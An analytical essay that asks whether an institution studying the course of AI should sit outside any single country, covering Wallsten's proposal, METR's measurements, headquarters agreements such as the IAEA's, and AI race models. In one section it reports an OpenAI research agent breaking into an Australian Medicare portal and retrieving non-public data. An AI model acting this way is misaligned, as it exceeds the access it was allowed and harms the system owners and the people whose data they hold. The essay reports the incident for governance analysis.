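# Should an institution that analyses the course of AI sit outside any single country?

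## What an institution that studies the course of AI would do

AI is developing quickly, and the people who must decide what to do about it, including ministers, company boards and voters, mostly depend on other people's accounts of where it stands and where it is going. The AI trajectory is the past and projected course of what AI systems can do, what goes into building them, how widely people use them and with what effects. An analytical institution produces evidence and analysis but cannot make or enforce rules. A general-purpose one would cover the whole AI trajectory for many kinds of user, whereas most existing groups focus on one risk, one sector or one client.

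*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten 2026) sets out a detailed plan for a new analytical institution. Scott Wallsten, an economist who heads the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, thinks governments are arguing about how to govern AI before anyone has worked out the concepts needed for that debate. By his count, "AI safety" alone has at least four meanings, so people at summits talk past one another. His plan is easier to judge against the work that analysts of AI already do, which falls into roughly five kinds.

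### Five kinds of analytical work

The best-known measurements of AI capability come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR gives AI models many tasks that people have also done, and it scores each task's difficulty by how long the people took. A model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, in human time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In METR's original series, the time horizon of the best models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the work with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but judgment lagged behind coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered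 none of the designs useful.

Measurements of this kind need outside checking. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and so the same number of doublings.

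Synthesis means reviewing existing research and drawing overall conclusions from it. The current example is the International AI Safety Report, which over 100 experts wrote with the backing of more than 30 countries.

Forecasters extrapolate from measurements. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their group, the AI Futures Project, originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) it would take to get an "automated coder". This is an AI good enough that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They acknowledge that it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to start from coding uplift (*u*), the factor by which AI speeds up engineers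 at the leading companies. They estimate how long *u* − 1 takes to double, then extrapolate until *u* reaches the level of an automated coder.

On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. Now all of them expect one in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. That is a large revision to base on one study, and any errors in the study now carry over into the forecast.

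Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks forecasts of this kind are badly off. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. Inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than you would expect from METR's chart or from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project's leaders. (A scenario is a detailed account of how events might unfold, which its writers need not think the most likely.) Naam also points out that Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up, has not released data of the same detail and quality, so outsiders cannot repeat his check there.

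Another kind of work is modelling how states and firms interact, treating them as players who each choose a course based on what the others may do. In Stuart Armstrong's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which Wallsten calls the canonical model of an AI race, development teams trade off speed against safety. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) model what happens to a race when the racers share or withhold safety information. Wallsten complains that this literature rests on little data.

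Finally, when things go wrong, somebody has to establish what the AI systems did and why, before the parties settle on conflicting accounts. Autonomous AI agents were behind several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026, and METR took on an investigation of them, separate from its study of Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

The organisations that do these kinds of work include:

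- Measuring capabilities: METR, in Berkeley; the UK AI Security Institute, in London; the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Department of Commerce.
- Synthesising research: the International AI Safety Report, with a secretariat in London; the UN Panel, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025.
- Forecasting and building scenarios: the AI Futures Project, in Berkeley.
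- Modelling states and firms: RAND, in Santa Monica, California; the Centre for the Governance of AI, in the United Kingdom.
- Explaining incidents: METR again; the Partnership on AI, in the United States, which Wallsten credits with the AI Incident Database.

METR appears twice, and no organisation appears all five times. Apart from the two syntheses, all the work listed here comes from organisations that operate under American or British law. A longer list would be slightly less American and British, since it could include the OECD, which monitors AI policy from Paris, but it would still not include one body that does everything.

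This work differs from regulation and inspection. A regulator tells a company what it may do and can penalise it for disobeying. An inspector checks whether a company or a state is keeping to a rule, and has some right to look. An analyst can only publish and hope to persuade. METR's study of Anthropic resembled an inspection in that it took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express, and drew on staff interviews and unreleased models. But METR could not compel Anthropic to cooperate, and it did not have the final say over what was made public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's acknowledgement that the public version lacks some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, and notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

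### Wallsten's proposal

Wallsten proposes a small institution with ten senior scholars, four postdoctoral researchers, and 20 to 30 visitors a year who stay for three to six months. His itemised budget comes to $11.62 million a year. For contrast, he cites a plan for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, with €35 billion and 3,000 staff. He would put the institution well away from Washington and Brussels because he believes people who live among officials start to think like them.

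He proposes that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, fund the institution by paying about $250 million into an irrevocable trust. After that they would have no say in the institution, with no board seats or veto, and could not take the money back. Drawing 5% a year from the trust would provide $12.5 million annually, enough to run the institution indefinitely. Annual corporate grants would give the companies leverage over it every year.

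The trust is the most attractive part of the plan but also the least secure. In his own budget, Wallsten assumes no endowment income, even once the institution is mature. He also notes that the founders of the Santa Fe Institute, the research centre in New Mexico that he takes as his structural model, envisioned an endowment of $300 million, but that forty years later it runs on $9 to $11 million a year, with recurring deficits. An institution that had to raise money every year while waiting for its endowment would spend those years dependent on its funders, which is what the endowment is meant to prevent.

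The scholars would assess each year whether companies' safety frameworks (their published policies for managing dangerous capabilities) constrain what the companies do. They would also maintain a library of formal models of AI competition, write scenario analyses for regulators and legislators, and publish an analysis after each governance failure so that the parties could argue from shared facts. This work covers three of the five kinds, namely modelling, scenarios and the explanation of incidents. The annual assessment is a sort of policy evaluation that doesn't fit neatly into any of the five. Wallsten leaves synthesis to the UN Panel, which he regards as a complement, and the measurement of models to those who already do it.

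Wallsten insists that the institution should not need access to proprietary models or training data. The strategists at RAND, the American think tank that developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence, had to know how destructive the weapons were and how fast they could arrive, but they did not need any uranium. Wallsten adds that an institution that relies on corporate goodwill for access will tend to avoid conclusions that put that goodwill at risk.

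This seems right about goodwill but doubtful about access. The Indian Express reports that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That estimate includes unreleased models. thezvi concedes that, from the public models alone, one could still have argued that the rate had not changed apart from a single jump. A theorist of AI competition surely needs to know how fast the technology is improving, as RAND needed to know the destructive power of a bomb, and in 2026 some of the evidence was held inside a company. Wallsten's scholars could take the number from METR, but they would then be relying on METR's access and be subject to the same redactions.

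Wallsten argues against giving the money to an existing body, citing problems at several of them. Government institutes change purpose when governments change, as the US one did within two years. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, and he thinks neither poor work nor a lack of money was the cause. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology relies heavily on one philanthropic funder. The Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded and largely paid for, has drifted towards guidance that everyone can agree on. He also thinks institutions come to favour questions they can answer. National AI institutes test models, he says, because testing is measurable, while there are few studies of whether summits or codes of conduct change what developers do.

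These cases are a good argument for careful legal and financial design, but weaker evidence that an institution would produce the missing ideas if it survived long enough. Wallsten partly admits this when he says nobody will ever know whether the concepts of nuclear strategy would have emerged without RAND.

Wallsten devotes a section to why he might be wrong. Heavy regulation can entrench the large companies that can afford to comply, and governing AI may turn out to mean governing computing in general, which may be impossible. Both points count against regulating AI more than against studying it, and his institution would be free to conclude that regulation is a mistake. A more awkward objection is that the world already has workable designs, such as international certification in aviation and shipping, and should adapt them. Wallsten grants that the investment is misdirected if this is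 true, but he replies that nobody yet understands AI competition well enough to know which design to adapt.

Others would prefer several overlapping bodies to a single one. Wallsten answers that several bodies would still need a common vocabulary, and that the field has too few good people to divide among them at the start. He says he is arguing for the first such institution, not the only one. He also considers the possibility that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, does not present a well-defined problem with few owners and one catastrophe to avoid. He does not rebut this, but argues that $12 million a year is a small loss if the institution proves unnecessary, while going without its ideas could do far more harm. He says the founders should revise or abandon the design if, after five years, the research has not informed a single policy decision, regulatory design or corporate governance choice.

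He calls it "an open question" whether the institution should begin from one country's or one group's perspective. He starts by assuming that its frameworks cannot serve only one side of a competition, and he observes that India and the members of the African Union have interests of their own beyond keeping up in a race. But he does not rule out a national base, because RAND worked for one side of the Cold War and its concepts proved useful to both.

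### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Whether a national base would matter depends on what makes people use evidence. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), Cash, Clark and colleagues argued that science is more likely to influence action when those who produce it attend to three attributes at once. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) defines all three. Evidence is credible if users think it meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. It is salient if it bears on choices they face and reaches them in time. It is legitimate if they think the process behind it was unbiased and fair, and took account of their values and concerns.

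A scientific assessment needs to be sound, fair and relevant to its users, and strength in one of these does not make up for the lack of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was a large scientific review intended mainly for the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity. Those governments had little interest in the questions the assessors chose. However sound its science and fair its procedure, the review did not help them with the decisions they faced, and they largely ignored it.

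Users judge all three attributes for themselves, so one report can pass with one audience and fail with another. Efforts to raise one attribute can lower another. Cash and colleagues observe that isolating scientists from politics protects credibility but tends to reduce salience, because the people who will use the answers no longer help to choose the questions. Wallsten's campus far from any capital runs this risk, and his remedy is a single senior employee who tracks upcoming decisions and gets the relevant papers to the people making them.

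That employee could do little about legitimacy. Cash and colleagues report that problems of legitimacy regularly arise when assessments involve both rich and poor countries. People in a developing country may find an assessment sound and relevant but still set it aside if they believe that nobody considered their views in making it.

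## What it means to sit outside a single jurisdiction

One answer to this problem of legitimacy is to put the institution outside any single country, so that no government can treat it as its own. A jurisdiction is the territory and people over which one legal authority can make and enforce law. No institution can escape jurisdiction entirely, because its analysts, servers and bank accounts are all in some country. Being outside a single jurisdiction can therefore only mean that there are limits on what any one country can do to the institution.

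### Seven properties

Whether an institution sits outside a single jurisdiction is easiest to judge one property at a time. It is outside on a given property if no country can settle that matter alone, whether by passing a law, stopping a payment or giving an order. Seven properties matter: the founding instrument, the legal seat, who appoints the leaders, who funds the institution, who employs the staff, who approves the text, and whose law governs the data.

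Whoever can amend the founding instrument can change the institution or close it. RAND became an independent non-profit in 1948 under American law, which still governs it. A treaty commits several states, none of which can rewrite it alone, although each can usually leave. The UN General Assembly set up the UN Panel with a resolution rather than a treaty, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which passed without a vote. No parliament had to ratify it, and presumably a later Assembly could alter the panel just as easily. Wallsten cites McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987), who argued that political sponsors have most influence over an agency at its creation, when they build their preferences into its rules. If so, an institution's founders need as much scrutiny as its later funders.

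An institution's legal seat determines which country's courts can hear claims against it and which country's police can enter its offices. Some institutions have immunities that restrict both.

No single country could have picked the members of the UN Panel. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates before Secretary-General António Guterres chose 40. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, reports that the General Assembly then voted to appoint them for three years from February 2026. Sharing the power to appoint can worry a government because its rivals get a share. The Inquirer also reports that the US representative, Lovelace, complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had handled the appointments and about the possible influence of authoritarian regimes.

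The UN Panel's funders are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) complains that the panel has not disclosed the amounts, any conditions, or its members' individual interests, but says this is not evidence of capture. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, September 2026) goes further and alleges that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if that is true, ties to AI companies' backers would not put the panel under any one country's control. Tucker and colleagues treat independence from industry and independence from states as separate, and an institution could have either without the other.

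The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, costs only about $6–8 million a year by Wallsten's figures, because it does not pay its experts. Universities and laboratories in their home countries pay their salaries. A government that employs some of these experts can promote them, dismiss them or refuse them time off, so it has power over them that it does not have over the IPCC.

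Who approves the text matters most to readers who want to know whether anyone softened the findings. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. Tucker and colleagues consider this a more serious problem for the IPCC's independence than funding, and they find it unclear whether states will filter the UN Panel's reports in a similar way.

Finally, the institution needs data from AI companies. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports the UN Panel's findings that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%, and that companies from these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Immunities may protect a company's records once the institution has them, but American or Chinese law usually determines whether the company may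 hand them over, wherever the institution is based.

### How a headquarters agreement works

An intergovernmental body is one that states create and govern. It usually gets its legal protection from a headquarters agreement, a treaty with the country where it has its offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, signed one with Austria in December 1957 and published it in *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959).

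Austria recognises the "extraterritoriality" of the IAEA's headquarters, but Austrian law, including the law against theft, still applies inside the building. Austrian courts also have jurisdiction over what happens there. Both rules hold except where Austria's agreement with the agency provides otherwise.

The agreement is valuable because of its exceptions. The IAEA can make regulations for its headquarters where it needs them to do its work, and any Austrian law that conflicts with them does not apply there. If Austria thinks the IAEA has overreached and the two cannot agree, three arbitrators decide. Each side chooses one, and those two choose the chairman. The IAEA's regulation stands until they decide. Otherwise, the host could enforce its own law during the dispute, which might disrupt the organisation for years even if the host eventually lost.

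Austrian officials on duty and people serving court papers may enter the IAEA's headquarters only with the consent of its Director General. In return, the IAEA must not shelter people who are avoiding arrest. Austria may not search or confiscate the IAEA's property, open its archives, or censor or intercept its official communications. The IAEA is immune from lawsuits unless it waives that immunity, and even then a successful claimant cannot seize its property.

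Other clauses let the IAEA publish freely in Austria so long as it respects copyright, and protect its officials from legal action there for what they say, write or do in their official capacity, even after they leave the agency. An official could not be sued for libel in Austria over a report that embarrassed the government, but a junior official could be sued for hitting someone with a car on the way home. Senior officials have the wider immunities of diplomats. Austrian citizens on the staff get weaker protection than their foreign colleagues, which is a reason for such a body not to recruit mostly from its host country.

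Austria still has some power over the IAEA. Reasonable fire and sanitary rules apply, the IAEA needs the government's permission to raise funds in the country, and it relies on Austria for police, electricity and water. But the government cannot override the headquarters agreement simply by invoking national security. It has to approach the IAEA and agree with it on the necessary measures. The government also cannot end the agreement alone. The agreement lapses if both sides consent or if the IAEA moves its permanent headquarters out of Austria.

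All this binds only Austria. The agreement makes the IAEA's archives inviolable "wherever located", but it would not stop an American court from ordering a search of a server in Virginia, because the United States is not a party. Protection elsewhere requires a separate agreement with other states. Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975), East Germany's law gazette, printed one such agreement, which makes representatives at IAEA meetings immune from arrest and their papers inviolable.

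Immunity also makes it harder for people with a grievance to sue the institution. The *International Atomic Energy Agency Immunity Case* (2021) reports an Austrian case from 2016 about whether an employee's right of access to a court overrode the IAEA's immunity. The claimant could instead go to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. A new institution with immunities would need to give its own staff a comparable option. The IAEA's agreement requires it to provide ways of settling contract disputes and claims against officials whose immunity it has not waived.

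A private body cannot count on such an agreement. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a network of researchers who study online information and AI, is a charitable foundation in Zurich. According to its *Transparency & Accountability*, IPIE follows Swiss charity law and has an outside auditor. Its *Board of Trustees* lists four trustees, from the United States, Nigeria, Switzerland and Sweden. IPIE is transnational in that its governance spans several countries, but it has the same legal status as any other charity in the canton.

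### Six bodies compared

The table scores six bodies on the seven properties. "Inside" means one country has a decisive hold, "outside" means no country does, and "partly" means one country has a real hold but shares it or cannot easily use it.

| Property | RAND | IPCC | IAEA | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | IPIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding instrument | Inside: American non-profit charter | Outside: two UN bodies set it up | Outside: treaty | Partly: summit of governments, with Britain as host | Outside: UN resolution | Inside: Swiss foundation |
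| Legal seat | Inside: California | Outside: Geneva, with UN immunities | Outside: Vienna, with its own immunities | Inside: London | Outside: UN immunities | Inside: Zurich |
| Who appoints the leaders | Partly: its own trustees | Outside: member governments | Outside: member states | Partly: Britain chose the chair; states name advisers | Outside: General Assembly | Outside: board from four countries |
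| Who pays | Inside: largely the US government | Outside: many governments | Outside: member states | Inside: largely Britain | Outside: three governments and a private fund | Partly: foundations, several of them American |
| Who employs the staff | Partly: RAND, under American law | Partly: a UN body for the secretariat, home employers for authors | Outside: the IAEA | Partly: British government and universities | Partly: the UN for support staff, home employers for members | Partly: the foundation, under Swiss law |
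| Who approves the text | Partly: RAND | Outside: governments jointly | Outside: its own secretariat | Outside: the chair and writers | Unclear: states' role unsettled | Outside: its own researchers |
| Whose law governs the data | Inside: American | Outside: mostly published research | Partly: archives immune, but states control access | Partly: mostly published research, with a London secretariat | Partly: UN immunities, but companies answer to their own countries | Inside: Swiss |

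Some of these scores are arguable. For example, RAND's trustees do not take orders from the US government, so one could score RAND as "outside" if the question were only about independence from ministers. The scores should not be added up, because a safe archive does not make up for a funder who can close the institution.

The IPCC sits outside any single country in almost every respect, yet governments go through its summary sentence by sentence. They do this together, so no one country controls the text, but the process is still political. The International AI Safety Report depends on the British government as its host, but its chair and writers have the final say over its content. The IPCC's arrangement is therefore better for readers worried about British influence, and the Safety Report's for those worried about diplomats editing science.

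### Two invented institutes

Suppose a great power pays for an institute in Geneva through a grant it renews every year, and Switzerland gives the institute the same protection that Austria gives the IAEA. Suppose also that a non-profit in Chicago has trustees from ten countries, and that none of its sixty donors gives more than 5% of its budget. Which of the two sits further outside any single country?

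The Geneva institute sits outside any single country's jurisdiction in its legal seat and data. Nobody can search its files, and its staff need not fear a lawsuit over a report. The Chicago non-profit has to produce documents if American courts order it to, and the US government can refuse visas to its foreign researchers. But the Chicago non-profit's money and appointments are independent of any single country, while the Geneva institute's are not. No donor can close the Chicago non-profit by leaving, and its trustees answer to no government. The Geneva institute's staff all know that the great power can close it by not renewing the grant.

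The Chicago non-profit therefore looks better placed to publish findings that a powerful government will dislike. A government that attacks it through the law has to do so openly, and the non-profit can fight back in court, whereas a funder need only express disappointment when the grant comes up for renewal. The Geneva institute is the better choice for holding confidential records supplied by companies in rival countries, at least if those companies trust its funder not to ask to see them. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a study of international institutions as models for AI, similarly concludes that which institution to copy matters less than which functions somebody needs to perform for AI.

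Different funding would change the comparison. Meta, which owns Facebook, has already set up an irrevocable trust of the kind Wallsten proposes, with $280 million for its Oversight Board, the body that reviews its decisions about users' posts. The trustees choose the board's members. If the great power endowed the Geneva institute on those terms, it would lose the influence that comes with yearly funding and keep only the influence it had as founder. The institute would then be more outside than the Chicago non-profit on nearly every property. The trust would still have to be based somewhere, though, as Meta's is in Delaware, where American law applies.

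IPIE is the nearest real case to the invented Swiss institute with foreign money, though it has several large donors rather than one. Ford Foundation's *General Support* (2024) records a grant of $700,000 over three years, and IPIE (2024) announced $750,000 from the Knight Foundation. Both foundations are American. Despite IPIE's Swiss address, the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Deep-Pocketed Donors Bankroll Global Panel Cracking Down On 'Misinformation'*, from a partisan American outlet, attacked it on the ground that its donors had a history of funding left-wing causes.

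### The argument to test

The case for putting an institution outside any single country has five premises:

1. The important questions about the AI trajectory cross borders.
2. Other countries discount evidence from one country's institution.
3. Moving the institution outside cures this without subjecting its findings to political bargaining.
4. An outside body can get the evidence it needs.
5. It can work fast enough to be useful, and it can survive the loss of a major member.

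Therefore, an institution that analyses the AI trajectory must sit outside any single country.

At the UN Panel's first meeting, Guterres told its members that no country, company or field of research could see the full picture alone (United Nations, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). His claim is close to premise 1 but goes further, because a well-informed national institute could still answer a question that crosses borders.

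Premise 2 is about how users react, so it could be true even if the national institute's work were flawless. It could also be true of only some countries.

Premise 3 joins two claims that may conflict. States may trust an outside body because they take part in it, but taking part also lets them bargain over its findings. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes this tension in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* and warns that bodies that fail to manage it lose their authority.

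Premises 4 and 5 are practical. Premise 4 is mainly about the data property, and it is more demanding for a body that measures unreleased models than for one that reviews published papers. Premise 5 requires speed and survival separately, because a body that reports every month could still collapse when its largest contributor leaves, and one that lasts for decades could still always publish too late.

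If all five premises are true, an outside institution would be useful and feasible, but it does not quite follow that the institution must sit outside any single country. That conclusion also requires ruling out the alternatives, such as several national institutes that check one another's work, or a national institute with a foreign board. Even one national institution whose evidence other countries readily used would be a counterexample. RAND may be one, if Wallsten is right that its ideas served both sides in the Cold War.

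Sitting outside any single country does not guarantee that an institution will produce evidence that governments use. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was an international exercise, and governments largely ignored it.

The remaining possibility is that being outside is merely helpful, in that it makes some users more likely to use the institution's work but has drawbacks. The answer may differ by property and by kind of work. For example, ministers in Nairobi might read an institution's forecasts only if its trustees came from several continents, but they might not care whether its office was in California.

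## Why questions about the course of AI cross borders

Premise 1 is that the important questions about the course of AI cross borders. Here, a question crosses borders if an analyst who had all the evidence in one country still could not answer it. Many questions about AI don't, such as how many Danish hospitals use AI to read X-rays. The larger questions often do, for four reasons: the inputs to AI come from several countries, its effects reach countries that did not build it, figures from different countries often measure different things, and each country's pace depends on what it believes about its rivals.

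### Inputs

Companies in several countries contribute to making an advanced AI chip. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train leading models. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. Trager, Harack and colleagues point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that this supply chain is highly concentrated, though access to computing power is more dispersed. A decision in one country can therefore change what developers in another can do.

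To project how much computing power Chinese developers would have by the end of 2025, you had to predict decisions in both Washington and Beijing. In April, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. By August the government was willing to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue, and Chinese officials then discouraged their own companies from buying the chip.

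Still, most of this was in the newspapers, and a well-read analyst in California could have followed it about as well as one in Geneva. Inputs are therefore only a weak reason for an institution to sit outside any single country, though they are a reason for it to study many.

### Effects

In June 2026 an AI agent inside the American company OpenAI had the task of researching medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public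 data.

The agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. This may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

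Australia did not learn of the incident for twelve weeks. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI's email.

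Australia's systems had failed to detect the breach, and its officials learned of it only because OpenAI, an American company, told them. OpenAI knew what its agent had done, but Services Australia had to confirm that the vulnerability was real. An analyst measuring how often AI agents break into government systems would need records from the companies that run the agents and from the governments that run the systems, and the two are often in different countries.

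The direct harm was small, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. But the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the government's plan for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. Albanese suggested that the full review has not been published for national security reasons, so other governments with similar portals can read the recommendations but not the analysis behind them.

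Australia's remedy is a national one. If Australia can enforce a duty to report against a company in San Francisco, it will get the evidence without an international institution. That would help it deal with breaches of Australian systems, but would not show whether such breaches are becoming more common worldwide.

### Measurement

Evidence from one country may be misread in another. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that, as Wallsten notes, drew attention for its relatively low reported cost. The most widely repeated figure, about $5.6 million, was the one DeepSeek had given for V3, the model on which it built R1. It covered the price of renting chips for V3's final training run but left out earlier research and experiments. Some commentators nonetheless compared it with what American companies were spending on entire data centres. DeepSeek may well have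 been more efficient than its American rivals, but nobody could tell by how much from that comparison.

Capabilities raise the same difficulty. METR's best-known time horizons are for a 50% success rate, but the OpenAI figures Naam used are for 80%, which gives the same model a shorter horizon. If an institute in Beijing used one threshold and an institute in London used the other, a reader comparing their reports could easily misjudge which country was ahead.

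If governments published what they spend on "AI safety", the totals could look comparable while covering different kinds of work. Wallsten found four meanings of the term in use. Going by these, one government might count research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, another tests for dangerous capabilities, another the engineering of reliable products, and another the design of institutions to govern AI.

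### What rivals believe about each other

Bad comparisons do more harm when rivals act on them. Wallsten recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise not to train models above certain capability thresholds without proven safeguards. It would now delay development only if it was the frontrunner and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant, and it cited competitive pressure as a reason for the change. A government that wants its country to lead in AI has a similar reason to watch its rivals before deciding how careful to be.

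Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016, turned this into a mathematical model. It works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A higher *µ* means that skill matters more, relative to cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
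3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

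Take two teams, with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1. Team A's capability is 1.6 and Team B's is 1.2.

Suppose first that neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. Each has an even chance of winning. Cutting its safety from 1 to 0.99 would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point, but also add a full percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases where it wins. These effects cancel out, and larger cuts are worse, so both teams choose complete safety. Team A wins by 0.6 to 0.2, and there is no disaster.

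If each team instead knows only its own capability, in equilibrium it sets its safety level at half that capability, since weaker teams have more need to gamble. A chooses a safety level of 0.8 and B chooses 0.6. A wins by 0.8 to 0.6, with a 20% chance of disaster.

Finally, suppose both capabilities are public. B knows it is 0.4 behind and would accept almost any risk to get ahead, because a small chance of success is better than certain defeat. If A chose a safety level greater than its lead, B could overtake it, so A chooses 0.4. This gives A a score of 1.2, which B could match only by taking no precautions. A therefore wins, but the chance of disaster is 60%.

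Publicity has the opposite effect if the teams are far apart. If A has 1.4 and B has 0.2, A can take every precaution and still win, as long as it knows how far ahead it is. The table gives the chance of disaster for both pairs and the average over all possible pairs.

| What the teams know | Capabilities 1.6 and 1.2 | Capabilities 1.4 and 0.2 | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
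| Their own capability | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 60% | 0% | 42% |

So better knowledge of a rival can make a race more dangerous on average. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, though neither is ever safer than every team knowing nothing. Lower enmity makes the race much safer: if *e* falls to 0.5 in the two-team example, the average risks fall from 33% and 42% to 19% and 23%. Five teams with full enmity face a 60% risk even when they know nothing, and about 67% otherwise.

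These percentages describe an invented race and are not estimates of real danger. But in 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to knowing nothing, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Much of the work of METR and the AI Futures Project is meant to remove that ignorance.

Armstrong's model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds chance, using a number, *m*, for how decisive a lead is. A team whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 5 and 88% if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, this model approaches Armstrong's.

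This changes the result. In the main illustration, where *µ* is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, cutting corners gives too little advantage to tempt two close rivals, and the benefit of showing distant rivals that they are far apart outweighs the harm.

The paper illustrates both effects with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the United States hurried to build long-range missiles because it believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that it was. In 1961 the Americans discovered that the Soviets had only 4 missiles to their own 40. Accurate public figures might have calmed that race. By contrast, the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 showed that the two countries were close, and the United States responded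 by speeding up its delayed satellite project. These examples make the model easier to believe, but they don't test it, since they were chosen to illustrate effects that had already been derived.

According to Wallsten, RAND also argued in 2024 that secrecy can make rivals more suspicious of each other, because they cannot observe each other's AI capabilities. Taken together, this work gives no general reason to hide evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that sharing evidence always helps. The riskiest thing to publish would be a precise ranking of two close rivals in a race where a small lead decides the outcome. An institution outside any single country would face this problem more than a national institute, because it would presumably publish for everyone, while a national institute could show a sensitive finding only to its own government.

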